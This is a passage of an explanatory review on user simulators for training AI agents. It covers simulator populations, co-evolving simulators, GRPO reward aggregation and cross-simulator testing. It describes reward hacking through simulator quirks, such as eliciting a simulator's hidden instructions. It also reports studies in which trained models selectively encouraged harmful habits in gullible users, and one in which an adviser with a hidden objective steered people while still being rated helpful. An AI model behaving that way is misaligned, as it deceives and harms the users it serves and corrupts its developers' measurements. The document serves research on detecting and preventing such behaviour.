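# Diverse populations of user simulators versus a single co-evolving simulator

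## What is a user simulator, and how can an agent exploit one?

A user simulator is a program that plays the user's side of a conversation with an AI agent. Developers use simulators to train and test conversational agents, such as customer-service assistants, because training takes far more conversations than they could ask real people to hold, and a half-trained agent can harm its users. Researchers have built simulators for decades, at first from hand-written rules and statistics. Today's simulators are mostly large language models instructed to act as a user. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang et al., 2026) defines the task as drawing the user's next utterance $u_t$ from a probability distribution $P(u_t \mid C_{t-1}, \Psi)$, where $C_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far and $\Psi$ is the information the simulator has about the person it plays, such as age,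 knowledge or personal circumstances.

An agent that trains with a single unchanging simulator can learn habits that work only on that simulator. Researchers have proposed two main remedies. One is to train the agent with a population of simulators that differ in persona, behaviour, underlying model or training data. The other is to use a single co-evolving simulator, which changes during training in response to the agent.

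### The training loop

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated more than 20,000 practice tasks for agents that use software tools. In one task, the agent staffs a company's travel desk. The simulator's private instructions describe a director preparing for a board meeting. The director wants to add a business-class flight under 500 dollars to a trip the company has already approved, and then a hotel room at about 250 dollars. The agent starts without this information, but it has the company's travel rules and tools for reading and changing a booking database.

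The simulated director gives a user number and asks what services the desk offers. The agent looks up the account with a tool call, answers, searches for flights with another call, and asks for confirmation before writing the booking to the database. The director mentions the hotel only after the flight is booked. The conversation ends when the simulator sends a stop signal, when the conversation can't be recovered, or at 50 turns. A program then compares the database with the state it should have reached. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. For tasks without a checkable end state, such as help with writing, other projects have a language model read the conversation and score it.

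The last step changes the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its next reply or action. Most recent projects do this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and learns from how each conversation scored relative to the others. In the notation of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), attempt $i$ out of $G$, with reward $r_i$, receives an advantage

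$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the update makes the agent's choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and its choices in the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight at the travel task succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

Zeng and colleagues also take credit away from any single turn that broke a company rule or moved the database further from its target, so that the agent is not rewarded for mistakes it made in a conversation that ended successfully. Their main training run made 1,000 updates with eight attempts per task. If their batch size of 64 means 64 tasks, that comes to about half a million conversations.

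All eight attempts at a task use the same simulator. The formula favours whatever did better than the other attempts with that simulator, and it doesn't account for how a different user would have replied.

### The user as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything that determines what follows an agent's action. At the travel desk, it consists of the database, which responds to tool calls by fixed rules, and the user, who responds to the agent's messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) models the user as the environment's transition function, because what the agent observes next depends on how the user reacts to the conversation so far and the agent's latest reply. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the user as a dynamic part of the environment,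 not just as someone who sets a goal and grades the result. Replacing one simulator with another therefore changes the agent's training environment, even if the tasks, tools and reward stay the same.

A language model built to be a helpful assistant is an unrealistic user. It tends to write complete, well-ordered messages and go along with what the agent proposes, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience. Suh and colleagues describe such a simulator as a nearly deterministic environment, in which the same reply from the agent brings nearly the same response each time. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists several standard tests of tool-using agents that also make the agent's job easier, because the simulated user has the full task from the start. When *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) made simulated users less cooperative in four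 ways, leading models did markedly worse.

An agent trained with an accommodating simulator doesn't practise some skills. If the simulated director always gives the correct user number when first asked, the agent gains nothing by learning how to handle a wrong one.

The agent can also learn something misleading from the simulator. The director's instructions contain a trigger: if the agent sums up the current bookings and offers further help, the director moves on to the hotel. An agent could learn that a summary followed by an offer leads to the next part of the task, and then repeat both after every step with every user. It would be more damaging if the agent found a wording that gets the simulator to recite the rest of its instructions at once, since a real director has no script to recite. The simulator's prompt tells it to reveal only what the current step needs, but it may not always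 comply, and Zeng and colleagues list extracting extra hints as one form the problem could take.

Predictability matters because GRPO reinforces conversations that score above the rest of their group. If a simulator responds the same way each time, a trick that works once works nearly always. Conversations that contain it keep scoring higher, and each update strengthens it. A less predictable user would make the trick fail in some attempts, which would shrink its average advantage.

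Simulator exploitation means raising the training reward through a simulator's quirks without getting better at serving users. It differs from fooling the grader. In the travel task, the agent's phrasing can't affect the database comparison that grades it, but the agent can still exploit the simulator, because the simulator controls how easily the agent finds out what the database should contain. The agent doesn't need to intend to cheat, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that scored well, including behavior that relies on the simulator's quirks.

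The same thing happens with robots. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports on walking policies trained inside neural networks that imitated a robot's physics. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in those networks, but in all 80 episodes of the physics test. The networks had learned from 10,000 rows of recorded walking with no falls, so they could not represent failure. The failed policies had also drifted into regions where the simulator was wrong in their favour, with states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of a reference policy. By analogy, an agent cannot learn what annoys people from a user simulator that never gives up in annoyance.

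### One or many, frozen or updated

Two choices describe any training set-up of this kind: how many simulators the agent meets, and whether they change while it trains.

| | Frozen during training | Updated during training |
|---|---|---|
| **One simulator** | The usual set-up, with a single fixed simulator | A co-evolving simulator |
| **Many simulators** | A simulator population | A population whose members are also trained |

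The top left cell is the baseline that both remedies try to improve, and how strong that baseline is depends on the simulator. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, describes a simulator trained on human conversations and on records of what the users were thinking, then frozen while agents train with it. Those agents outperformed agents trained with an off-the-shelf GPT-5.5 as the user when both groups were tested with nine user models that were new to them. Using a better frozen simulator is therefore an alternative to both remedies.

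A simulator population is a fixed set of simulated users, from which the training program draws one for each conversation. A single language model can play all of them through persona conditioning, which gives the model a description of the user it should play. Different descriptions produce simulators that behave differently. Suh and colleagues built one of their training partners this way, drawing at random from a pool of descriptions, such as one of an impatient user who expects fast answers.

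A co-evolving simulator changes the column but not the row. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea outside conversation, in a toy navigation task where an agent must move through a narrow passage against a strong wind. The simulator starts with data from a random policy and models the wind in the passage incorrectly. A critic finds the region where the simulator's error is largest, the next rounds of learning concentrate there, and the final simulator captures the wind. This method can check its simulator against the true wind, but a user simulator that changes in response to an agent has no such reference unless somebody supplies data from real users.

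The bottom right cell combines both remedies, using many simulators and updating them. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) propose such a method, Co-Training, in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*. It optimises the agent against a population of trainable simulators. They attribute failures of single-simulator training to "simulator collapse", the tendency of one language model to keep giving its most typical response. If Co-Training outperforms training against one frozen simulator, the advantage could come from the number of simulators, the updating, or both together. To tell which, an experiment would also have to test many frozen simulators and a single updated one.

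### The LOGIGEN temperature experiment

Zeng and colleagues ran one of the clearest demonstrations of simulator exploitation, entirely within the top left cell. They kept one frozen simulator and changed only its temperature, a setting that controls how predictable it is.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token a score $z$ and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(z/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the model uses the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely. Suppose there are two candidate tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.1$ the ratio of their probabilities rises from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the model picks the more likely token 98% of the time. A simulator at low temperature therefore says nearly the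 same thing each time it is in the same situation.

The agent was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It learned by reinforcement learning on a subset of the LOGIGEN tasks, without first learning to imitate good conversations as the project's main models had. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user, at temperature 0.1 in one training run and 1.0 in the other. During training, the experimenters tested both agents on τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes as covering retail and airline customer service, along with a telecom section where the user can also operate tools. They ran the tests once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user and once with GPT-4.1, which comes from a different company and had no part in the training.

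The agent trained with the predictable simulator learned faster and reached a higher training reward. Its scores in tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user also stayed high to the end of training.

With GPT-4.1 as the user, the same agent's scores rose and then fell; in the retail section, they peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. The agent from the temperature 1.0 run earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or kept improving, and it eventually overtook the first agent.

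Zeng and colleagues conclude that the low-temperature agent had come to rely on response patterns peculiar to its simulator. Its higher reward is not enough to show this, because a simulator that follows its instructions more consistently is also easier to satisfy, and an agent could score higher with it without exploiting it. The stronger evidence comes from one agent on one benchmark. Late in training, its performance stayed steady with the familiar simulator but fell with the unfamiliar one, GPT-4.1, whereas a general breakdown of training would have lowered both. For about the first 600 steps, practice with the predictable simulator had also improved performance with GPT-4.1, so exploitation in this run came on top of real learning and then began to displace it.

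The agent's success with one other simulator fell. They write that its true competence at the tasks degraded, which goes a little further than the data. They infer exploitation from the curves, not from transcripts that show a trick, and no real users took part.

They conclude that more diversity in the simulator is the key to preventing exploitation, and they call temperature only an initial step. For future work, they propose simulators built on different models, varied personas, users who make mistakes or interrupt, and harder tasks. The experiment tested none of these. It also never updated the simulator, so it offers no evidence on co-evolution. Nor does it show why the higher temperature helped. Raising the temperature makes a simulator more varied, but also noisier and more likely to stray from its instructions. The agent may have become more robust because it met a wider range of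 plausible customers, or because random noise kept breaking its tricks. If noise was enough, a carefully designed population might add little further benefit.

### Telling exploitation from improvement

Choosing an agent by training reward alone would have meant choosing the wrong one in that experiment. Training reward can't serve as a test of exploitation, because it rises both when the agent serves users better and when it exploits a quirk of the simulator. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) separates solving a simulator, where a high score is the goal, from using one as a stand-in for the place where the agent will later work, where methods that look fast and capable in the simulator can mislead.

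Reward levels also depend on how demanding the simulator is. *DuetSim* (2024) introduced a simulator built from two language models and compared it with ABUS, an older rule-based simulator. Dialogue systems trained and tested with DuetSim scored much worse than those trained and tested with ABUS, but systems trained with DuetSim did better on a simulator they had not trained with. Ranking the two simulators by the reward that systems earned with them would therefore have wrongly put ABUS first.

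One proper test is cross-simulator evaluation, in which experimenters test each trained agent with every simulator, including held-out simulators, which that agent never trained with. The method is older than language-model simulators. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) credits it to Schatzmann and colleagues in 2005, who found that a strategy learned with a good user model still performed well on poor ones. Because some simulators are easier to succeed with than others, a fair comparison tests different agents on the same simulator. One agent's scores across several simulators reflect both the agent's weaknesses and the simulators' weaknesses.

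Many published results do not meet this standard. Zeng and colleagues report a 79.5% success rate on τ²-bench for their best model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing, so only the tasks were new to the agent. Qian and colleagues found that agents trained with GPT-4o as the user generally did better, in tests that also used GPT-4o, than agents trained with a cheaper model. They thought the match between training and testing was a likely reason, but GPT-4o is also the stronger model, so their comparison cannot separate the two effects.

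How much a cross-simulator test reveals depends on how different the simulators are. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a plain role-playing simulator, and language-model judges scored its conversations out of 100:

| User at test time | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role-playing simulator it trained with | 68.5 | 88.5 | 20.0 |
| Role-player whose first message came from a real user | 63.3 | 82.9 | 19.6 |
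| Role-player with random personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 16.7 |
| Held-out simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.1 | 73.0 | 11.9 |

The assistant kept most of its gain with the two other role-players, which ran on the same language model as the training simulator, but lost two fifths of it with a simulator trained on human writing. A cross-simulator evaluation will not detect habits that all the test simulators share.

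The other test uses held-out real users, who talk to the finished agent but whose conversations were not used to train the agent or its simulators. Suh and colleagues had 283 participants work on writing tasks with two anonymous assistants side by side, for at least five turns, choosing the better reply at each turn. The assistant from the table won 50.6% of the time against its own untrained starting point (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9). It had gained 20 points with its training simulator but showed no detectable gain with people. The judges that supplied the reward may also have been flawed, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, because a second assistant trained under the same judges with a human-trained simulator did beat the starting point with these participants.

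Testing an agent with real people shows little about its training unless a comparison agent is tested with the same people. Qian and colleagues tested two of their trained models with human partners in two guessing games, and the models scored higher than they had with GPT-4o as the user. In the game where the agent has to work out what the other player has in mind, the smaller model's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78. In the logs, GPT-4o mostly answered yes, no or maybe, while people treated the game as a joint effort and volunteered hints, which probably explains the higher scores. Those hints would have helped an untrained model as well, so a high score with real users can reflect helpful users as much as a good agent.

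## What does training against a population of simulators reward?

Training against a population of simulators usually reinforces a behaviour only if it earns reward with several of them. The strictness of this requirement depends on how the developer combines the simulators' rewards into one objective.

### Ways to combine the rewards

Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns with simulator $i$, in a population of $N$. The simplest objective is the mean:

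$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i(\pi)$$

A training program optimizes the mean across simulators when it draws one uniformly at random for each task. This encourages behaviour that works with most simulators and needs no extra components, but it can serve unusual users poorly. If an agent gains 0.01 with each of 99 simulators and loses 0.99 with the hundredth, the mean is unchanged. A developer who knows how common each type of user is can replace the equal weights of $1/N$ with those shares, but a rare type will still count for little.

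The worst-case objective counts only the simulator that the agent handles worst:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{i} J_i(\pi)$$

Rewarding the agent's lowest score across the simulators protects unusual users, because the agent can't make up for failing one simulator by doing better with the others. But if no agent could satisfy one of the simulators, such as a customer who insists on a flight that doesn't exist, the lowest score stays low whatever the agent does, and the agent learns nothing useful from it.

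*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) reports both problems in agents that learn to navigate around obstacles. Randomly placed obstacles rarely formed anything like a maze, so agents that did well on average failed in real mazes. When a second program placed the obstacles to minimise the agent's reward, it tended to wall off the goal completely.

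A compromise is to keep all the simulators in the objective but shift weight towards those that the agent handles badly:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{-\eta J_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\eta J_j}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the weight on simulator $i$, and $\eta$ sets how sharply the weights respond to low reward. At $\eta = 0$ all the weights are equal, which gives the mean. As $\eta$ grows, nearly all the weight moves to the simulator with the lowest reward. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of this form, written in terms of loss instead of reward, for groups of mathematics problems. It proves that the weights correspond to a smooth version of the worst-case objective, which differs from the true worst case by at most $(\ln N)/\eta$. The program multiplies the advantages that GRPO computes for each conversation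 or answer by the weight of its group, up to a cap, instead of drawing the difficult groups more often.

Shifting weights add a risk. The program has to estimate how badly each group is doing from noisy samples, so a few unlucky groups can get most of the weight. In a small test on the MATH benchmark, ordinary GRPO solved 33.9% of the problems in its worst group at the first attempt. One weighted version reached 37.7%, but its weight became concentrated on about 12 groups. A version that smoothed its estimates over time spread its weight over about 24 groups and reached 39.6%. Panaganti and colleagues did not test this on simulated users, who may be harder to sort into groups than mathematics problems.

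Another option, minimising the largest regret, deals with the impossible customer. Regret is the gap between the best reward any agent could earn with a simulator and the reward this agent earns:

$$\text{Regret}_i(\pi) = J_i^{*} - J_i(\pi)$$

An impossible customer produces no regret, because even the best achievable reward $J_i^{*}$ is low. Dennis and colleagues estimated this reward by training a second agent in the same mazes. Agents trained with their method coped better with unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with random or worst-case placement. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a regret objective to language models trained with GRPO.

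### When a trick stops paying

Suppose the agent at the travel desk finds a wording that makes one simulator recite the rest of its instructions. The wording raises the agent's average reward with that simulator by 0.30. It confuses every other simulator slightly, which costs the agent 0.05 with each. If $k$ of the $N$ simulators have the flaw, using the wording with everyone changes the mean reward by

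$$\frac{0.30\,k - 0.05\,(N-k)}{N}$$

| Population | Change in mean reward |
|---|---|
| 1 simulator, which has the flaw | +0.30 |
| 4 simulators, 1 with the flaw | +0.0375 |
| 8 simulators, 1 with the flaw | −0.006 |
| 8 simulators, 2 with the flaw | +0.0375 |

With four simulators, the trick still raises the average reward, but only by an eighth as much as before, so training reinforces it more slowly. With eight, it slightly lowers the average reward, and training gradually removes it. If two of the eight simulators share the flaw, the trick raises the average reward again.

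Training rewards the trick when more than one seventh of the simulators have the flaw. A larger population therefore helps only if the added simulators lack the flaw. In a population of 100, training would still reward the trick if 15 had it.

The other objectives can reward the same trick differently. The table below compares an honest agent with one that uses the trick on all of the simulators, where one of the eight simulators is flawed. It assumes these are the only two policies available.

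| Objective | Honest agent earns 0.60 with all eight | Honest agent earns 0.30 with the flawed simulator and 0.60 with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Trick loses (−0.006) | Trick loses (−0.006) |
| Worst-case reward | Trick loses (0.60 falls to 0.55) | Trick pays (0.30 rises to 0.55) |
| Largest regret | Trick pays (0.30 falls to 0.05) | Trick pays (0.30 falls to 0.05) |

Worst-case training strongly discourages the trick as long as the flawed simulator is no harder than the others. If the flawed simulator is the hardest, worst-case training rewards the trick, and adding more simulators doesn't help. Training with shifting weights has the same weakness. At $\eta = 5$, the hard, flawed simulator would carry 39% of the weight, well above the one seventh (about 14%) at which the trick becomes advantageous.

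Regret does worst here because the best achievable reward with the flawed simulator includes reward from the trick, so an honest agent appears to fall short. This problem is small in a maze, because reaching the goal is what the designer wants. But with a user simulator, a second agent trained to show what reward is achievable may score highly by exploiting the simulator.

An agent may get a low reward with a simulator because the simulator represents a demanding customer, whom the agent should learn to serve, or because it behaves in a way no customer would. Objectives that concentrate on difficult simulators help in the first case and do harm in the second. The plain mean of the rewards is safer when only a few simulators have a flaw, though it protects unusual users the least.

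### Why GRPO needs one persona per group

These calculations compare average rewards, but GRPO learns by comparing several attempts at the same task. If the attempts involve different simulated users, the differences in reward reflect the users as well as the agent.

When Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with random personas, they dealt with the problem that scores depend partly on which user the agent draws. For example, the agent's replies might be equally good in all four attempts in a group, but two attempts draw an impatient user and score 6 out of 10, while the other two draw an easygoing user and score 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 1, so GRPO gives the conversations with the easygoing user an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The update then makes the agent more likely to repeat what it said to the easygoing user, only because that user was easier to please.

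Suh and colleagues therefore gave all five attempts in a group the same persona and drew a new one at random for each group. Their pool included a default user and users who ask for things the assistant can't do, wander off the subject, lose patience or type carelessly. Mixing personas within a group would add noise, which can easily obscure a penalty as small as 0.05. It would not consistently favour one kind of reply, because the effects of random draws tend to cancel over many groups.

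Grouping by persona also changes how much the trick is rewarded, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group. Suppose half the attempts in a group use the trick and nothing else affects the reward. The trick then earns an advantage of +1 with the flawed simulator and −1 with any other, whether the difference in reward is 0.30 or 0.05. Each simulator in effect has equal weight, so in a population of four, the three that penalize the trick outweigh the one that rewards it.

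In practice, luck also affects the reward, and the more it does, the closer GRPO comes to following the mean. If rewards are pass-or-fail and the policy succeeds 60% of the time without the trick, it takes eight simulators, the same number as before, to stop training from favoring the trick.

### Flaws that simulators share

The example with two flawed simulators has a general form. For any behaviour, the reward with a simulator differs from what the behaviour would be worth with real users. Call the difference the simulator's error, and suppose that errors average zero over many behaviours, that each simulator's error has variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two simulators have correlation $r$. The variance of the population's average error is then

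$$\frac{1}{N^2}\left[N s^2 + N(N-1)\,r s^2\right] = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

The first term in the square brackets comes from each simulator's own error, and the second from the correlation between different simulators' errors. If the errors are unrelated, $r = 0$ and the variance falls from $s^2$ to $s^2/N$, so ten simulators remove 90% of it. At $r = 0.6$, ten simulators remove only 36%.

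| Correlation between errors | 1 simulator | 10 simulators | 100 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $s^2$ | $0.10\,s^2$ | $0.01\,s^2$ |
| 0.3 | $s^2$ | $0.37\,s^2$ | $0.307\,s^2$ |
| 0.6 | $s^2$ | $0.64\,s^2$ | $0.604\,s^2$ |

Adding simulators cannot reduce the variance below $r s^2$. At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number reduces it no more than 1.7 independent simulators would. Ten simulators with a correlation of 0.3 give a lower variance than any number with a correlation of 0.6, so a developer with ten simulators gains more by making them less alike than by adding more of the same kind.

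The effect on exploitation is smaller still, because reinforcement learning searches through many behaviours and keeps those with the highest reward, which tend to be the ones that the simulators overrate most. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Ten simulators with a correlation of 0.6 reduce the largest overestimate by only 20%.

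The formula is a useful guide to what a population can do, although real simulators don't share a single correlation and nobody can measure their errors without data from real users. Personas played by one language model are likely to share that model's tendencies, and even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes.

### Tricks for a recognised user

So far the agent has used the trick with every simulator or with none. An agent that can tell which simulator it is talking to can use the trick only where it works. If one of eight simulators is flawed, the agent gains 0.30 with that one and loses nothing with the others, so its mean reward rises by 0.0375. Worst-case rewards, shifting weights and regret don't discourage this either, because the agent does at least as well as before with every simulator.

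The agent can gain from the trick without reliably recognising the flawed simulator. If it uses the trick in a fraction $h$ of conversations with the flawed simulator and a fraction $f$ of conversations with the other seven, its mean reward changes by $(0.30h - 0.35f)/8$. This change is positive when $h$ is more than about 17% larger than $f$.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training can produce this kind of selective behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on ratings from simulated users. In the main experiment on this behaviour, the model played a therapist to users with problems such as gambling or smoking. Some users were "gameable", meaning the model could win good ratings from them by harmful means, here by encouraging the habit. The others preferred sound advice.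 The model also saw notes about each user hinting that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

In each round, the researchers collected 160 conversations and labeled the ten best-rated as good examples and the ten worst-rated as bad ones. They updated the model on these examples with KTO, a method that learns from such labels. They repeated the experiment with different shares of gameable users, down to 2%.

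Even when only 2% of users were gameable, or about three conversations in 160, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have drawn bad ratings from the other 98%, so the behaviour raised ratings only because the model could distinguish the two groups. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different from before training.

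The model could also learn to target gameable users without such a revealing hint. In further runs, where half the users were gameable, the researchers replaced the notes on character with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the difference and picked up the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the original notes. In another run the two kinds of user started out identical, so the model could tell them apart only through the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. In the travel-desk example, recognition that good would let the trick raise mean reward by about 0.02.

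Williams and colleagues expect those percentages to depend on how common gameable users are, since a model that tries a trick without being sure whom it faces risks a bad rating. A population therefore still offers some protection when the model can't reliably recognize gameable users. They add that paid annotators who rate finished replies are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them and gains only from tricks that work on annotators in general. The travel-desk sums also assumed that the agent knows nothing about the user, but this is hard to maintain in a conversation, where the agent can learn more about the user from every message.

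The experiment provides only indirect evidence about simulator populations. The simulated users also supplied the reward, and the researchers deliberately made some of them gameable to represent vulnerable people, which is a different kind of flaw from a simulator reciting its instructions. But selective behaviour can develop the same way in both settings, because it requires only that some users reward a behaviour others punish and that the agent has some evidence of which kind of user it is facing.

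Simulators built on different language models may provide such clues through their style. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, asked language models to name the family of the model that had written a given text. The models were best at recognising their own family and much weaker with others, although several could identify GPT models moderately well. Accuracy was 33.8% for models released before the guessing model's training data ended, and 14.9% for newer ones. These figures probably understate the risk in training, because the models guessed without practice and mostly from a single reply, whereas an agent in training is rewarded for any difference it can use, without having to name the model behind it.

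Later work suggests that recognition of gameable users could become a bigger problem as agents improve. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three settings adapted from Williams and colleagues, with half the users gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the rest. In the therapy setting, where the prompt stated the user's vulnerability, this difference tended to be smaller in larger models (a rank correlation with size of −0.84). In the other two settings, the models had to infer who was gameable from the way users wrote, and the difference tended to be greater in larger models (+0.81 when users asked for advice, +0.72 when they asked about politics).

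Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the advice setting step by step to resemble the therapy setting. The larger models came close to behaving as they had in therapy only after the researchers cast the chatbot as a therapist, stated the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to be better at both heeding an explicit warning and exploiting a subtle cue, and the clues that distinguish one simulator from another are mostly subtle.

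Eshuijs and colleagues trained with GRPO, which they argue makes harmful tricks harder to discover than KTO does. KTO picked the highest- and lowest-rated of 160 conversations, so one unusual reply with a high rating could shape the update. GRPO compared five attempts for the same user, and a behaviour the model almost never produces is unlikely to appear among them. Safety training had already made harmful replies rare, and two models without it were about as harmful as the smallest models that had it. Safety training probably wouldn't prevent the travel-desk trick, because it doesn't make a model less likely to use a harmless-looking phrase.

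Users' ratings may not expose selective behaviour. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated the advisers as helpful. An average over many test users can also hide a trick that the agent uses on 2% of them. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious replies from the training conversations, where the cues that trigger the behaviour are sure to be present.

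## Do varied personas and behaviours make agents more robust?

A developer can get varied users out of one simulator by writing personas by hand, having a program search for personas that resemble real people, or damaging the simulator's messages before the agent reads them. In two studies, agents did better after learning from conversations with more varied users. In a third, which damaged the messages, ordinary reinforcement learning with these harder users did not reliably help.

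### Hand-written personas

A hand-written persona may be one line in the prompt, such as an instruction to play an angry customer. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more detailed version with 23 attributes, including age bracket, patience, digital literacy and frustration. The program adds a little random noise to a profile's behavioural traits, sorts each into low, medium or high, and puts a matching sentence into the simulator's prompt.

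In about 49,000 conversations scored by a language model, agents met the goal 51.2% of the time with the budget-conscious persona and 67.0% with the easiest one. Khedar and colleagues think this spread reproduces the difficulty of real customers, but they have not yet had people judge whether the simulated users are realistic.

There is reason to doubt that varied personas make agents more robust. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that language models often overact persona instructions, which they call "Directive Amplification". Some tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, tell the simulator that it is "extremely distraught". Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions such as sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the benchmark's behavioural instructions and 514 without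 them.

When Zhu and colleagues removed these instructions from the retail tasks, a GPT-4.1 agent's average success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.4%, with gains under all six simulator models. In the airline tasks, the average barely changed. A population of hand-written personas may therefore include exaggerated customers unlike any the agent will meet, and the degree of exaggeration depends on the model playing them.

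Better-informed instructions don't necessarily make simulators more human-like overall. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote a persona prompt based on their findings about how people differ from simulators. In a small test on 50 tasks, some features of the simulator's behaviour became more human-like, but an overall index of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

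Zhu and colleagues instead based their simulator's instructions on chat logs. For each of 7,275 real users, GPT-4o wrote a profile of commands such as "Use 'hmm' or 'ahh' to indicate thinking or hesitation", with examples from that person's messages to show how strongly to apply them. A GPT-4o judge then compared simulated conversations with the real ones on five aspects of behaviour. The match rate rose from 24.2% without a profile to 45.3% with one. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way, while the average for the other four aspects rose from about 7% to only 33%.

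### Uncooperative users who still say what the task needs

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, by Shim and colleagues, defines four kinds of difficult user behaviour: asking for something the agent has no tool for, going off topic, losing patience, and sending short, unfinished messages. Separate components produce these behaviours, so they don't depend on a persona prompt alone. An impatient user, for instance, becomes more likely to get angry each time the agent reports a failure or takes too long.

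A tracker also keeps a list of every fact the task requires. If the simulator is about to end the conversation before stating them all, the tracker adds the missing facts to the simulator's message. If a message breaks off, the tracker counts the lost part as unsent, and the simulated user repeats it later. The researchers reran any conversation in which a required fact was still missing. The agent could therefore always learn what it needed, so a lower success rate reflects trouble with the user's behaviour.

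Simulated users who wandered off the subject reduced agents' success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative users across five agents and two benchmarks. This is partly because these users complain when the agent ignores their off-topic remarks, which uses up the limited number of steps.

Shim and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate successful conversations, with and without difficult users among the examples:

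| User at test time | Trained on cooperative users only | Trained with difficult users included |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Wanders off the subject | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Impatient | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |
| Average | 78.8% | 86.9% |

The agent improved with every kind of difficult user and did no worse with cooperative ones. But the same simulator produced the same four behaviours in training and testing. The experiment therefore shows that agents learn to handle the difficulties they practise, but not whether they cope better with unfamiliar ones.

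### Personas found by search

The method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), called Persona Policies, replaces the human persona writer with a program and then improves the program automatically.

The program takes a task, a list of behavioural traits and the number of personas to write. It asks a language model to propose all the personas at once, with each trait switched on or off for each persona, so that they differ. Further calls expand each persona into a couple of hundred words on how to type, when to push back and how readily to give out information. The program adds this text to the simulator's usual prompt, which still contains the customer's goal and facts.

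To score a program, the researchers run its personas in conversations with a fixed agent and reduce the user's side of each conversation to 19 numbers, which makes each conversation a point in a 19-dimensional space. Eight of the numbers describe style, such as words per message and politeness. Three describe how the user gives out information, including how much comes in the opening message. Five describe confusion and disagreement, such as how often the user contradicts the agent, and three describe reactions to errors, such as blaming the agent.

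The human-likeness score is the average probability of "human" assigned by a classifier trained to distinguish real users' conversations from the default simulator's. For customer service, the real conversations came from the study by Zhou and colleagues, in which participants played customers with assigned tasks.

A program could earn a high human-likeness score by writing one convincing persona ten times, so the researchers added a score for coverage. Let $F$ be the points produced by the personas on one task and $H$ the points from real conversations. The error is

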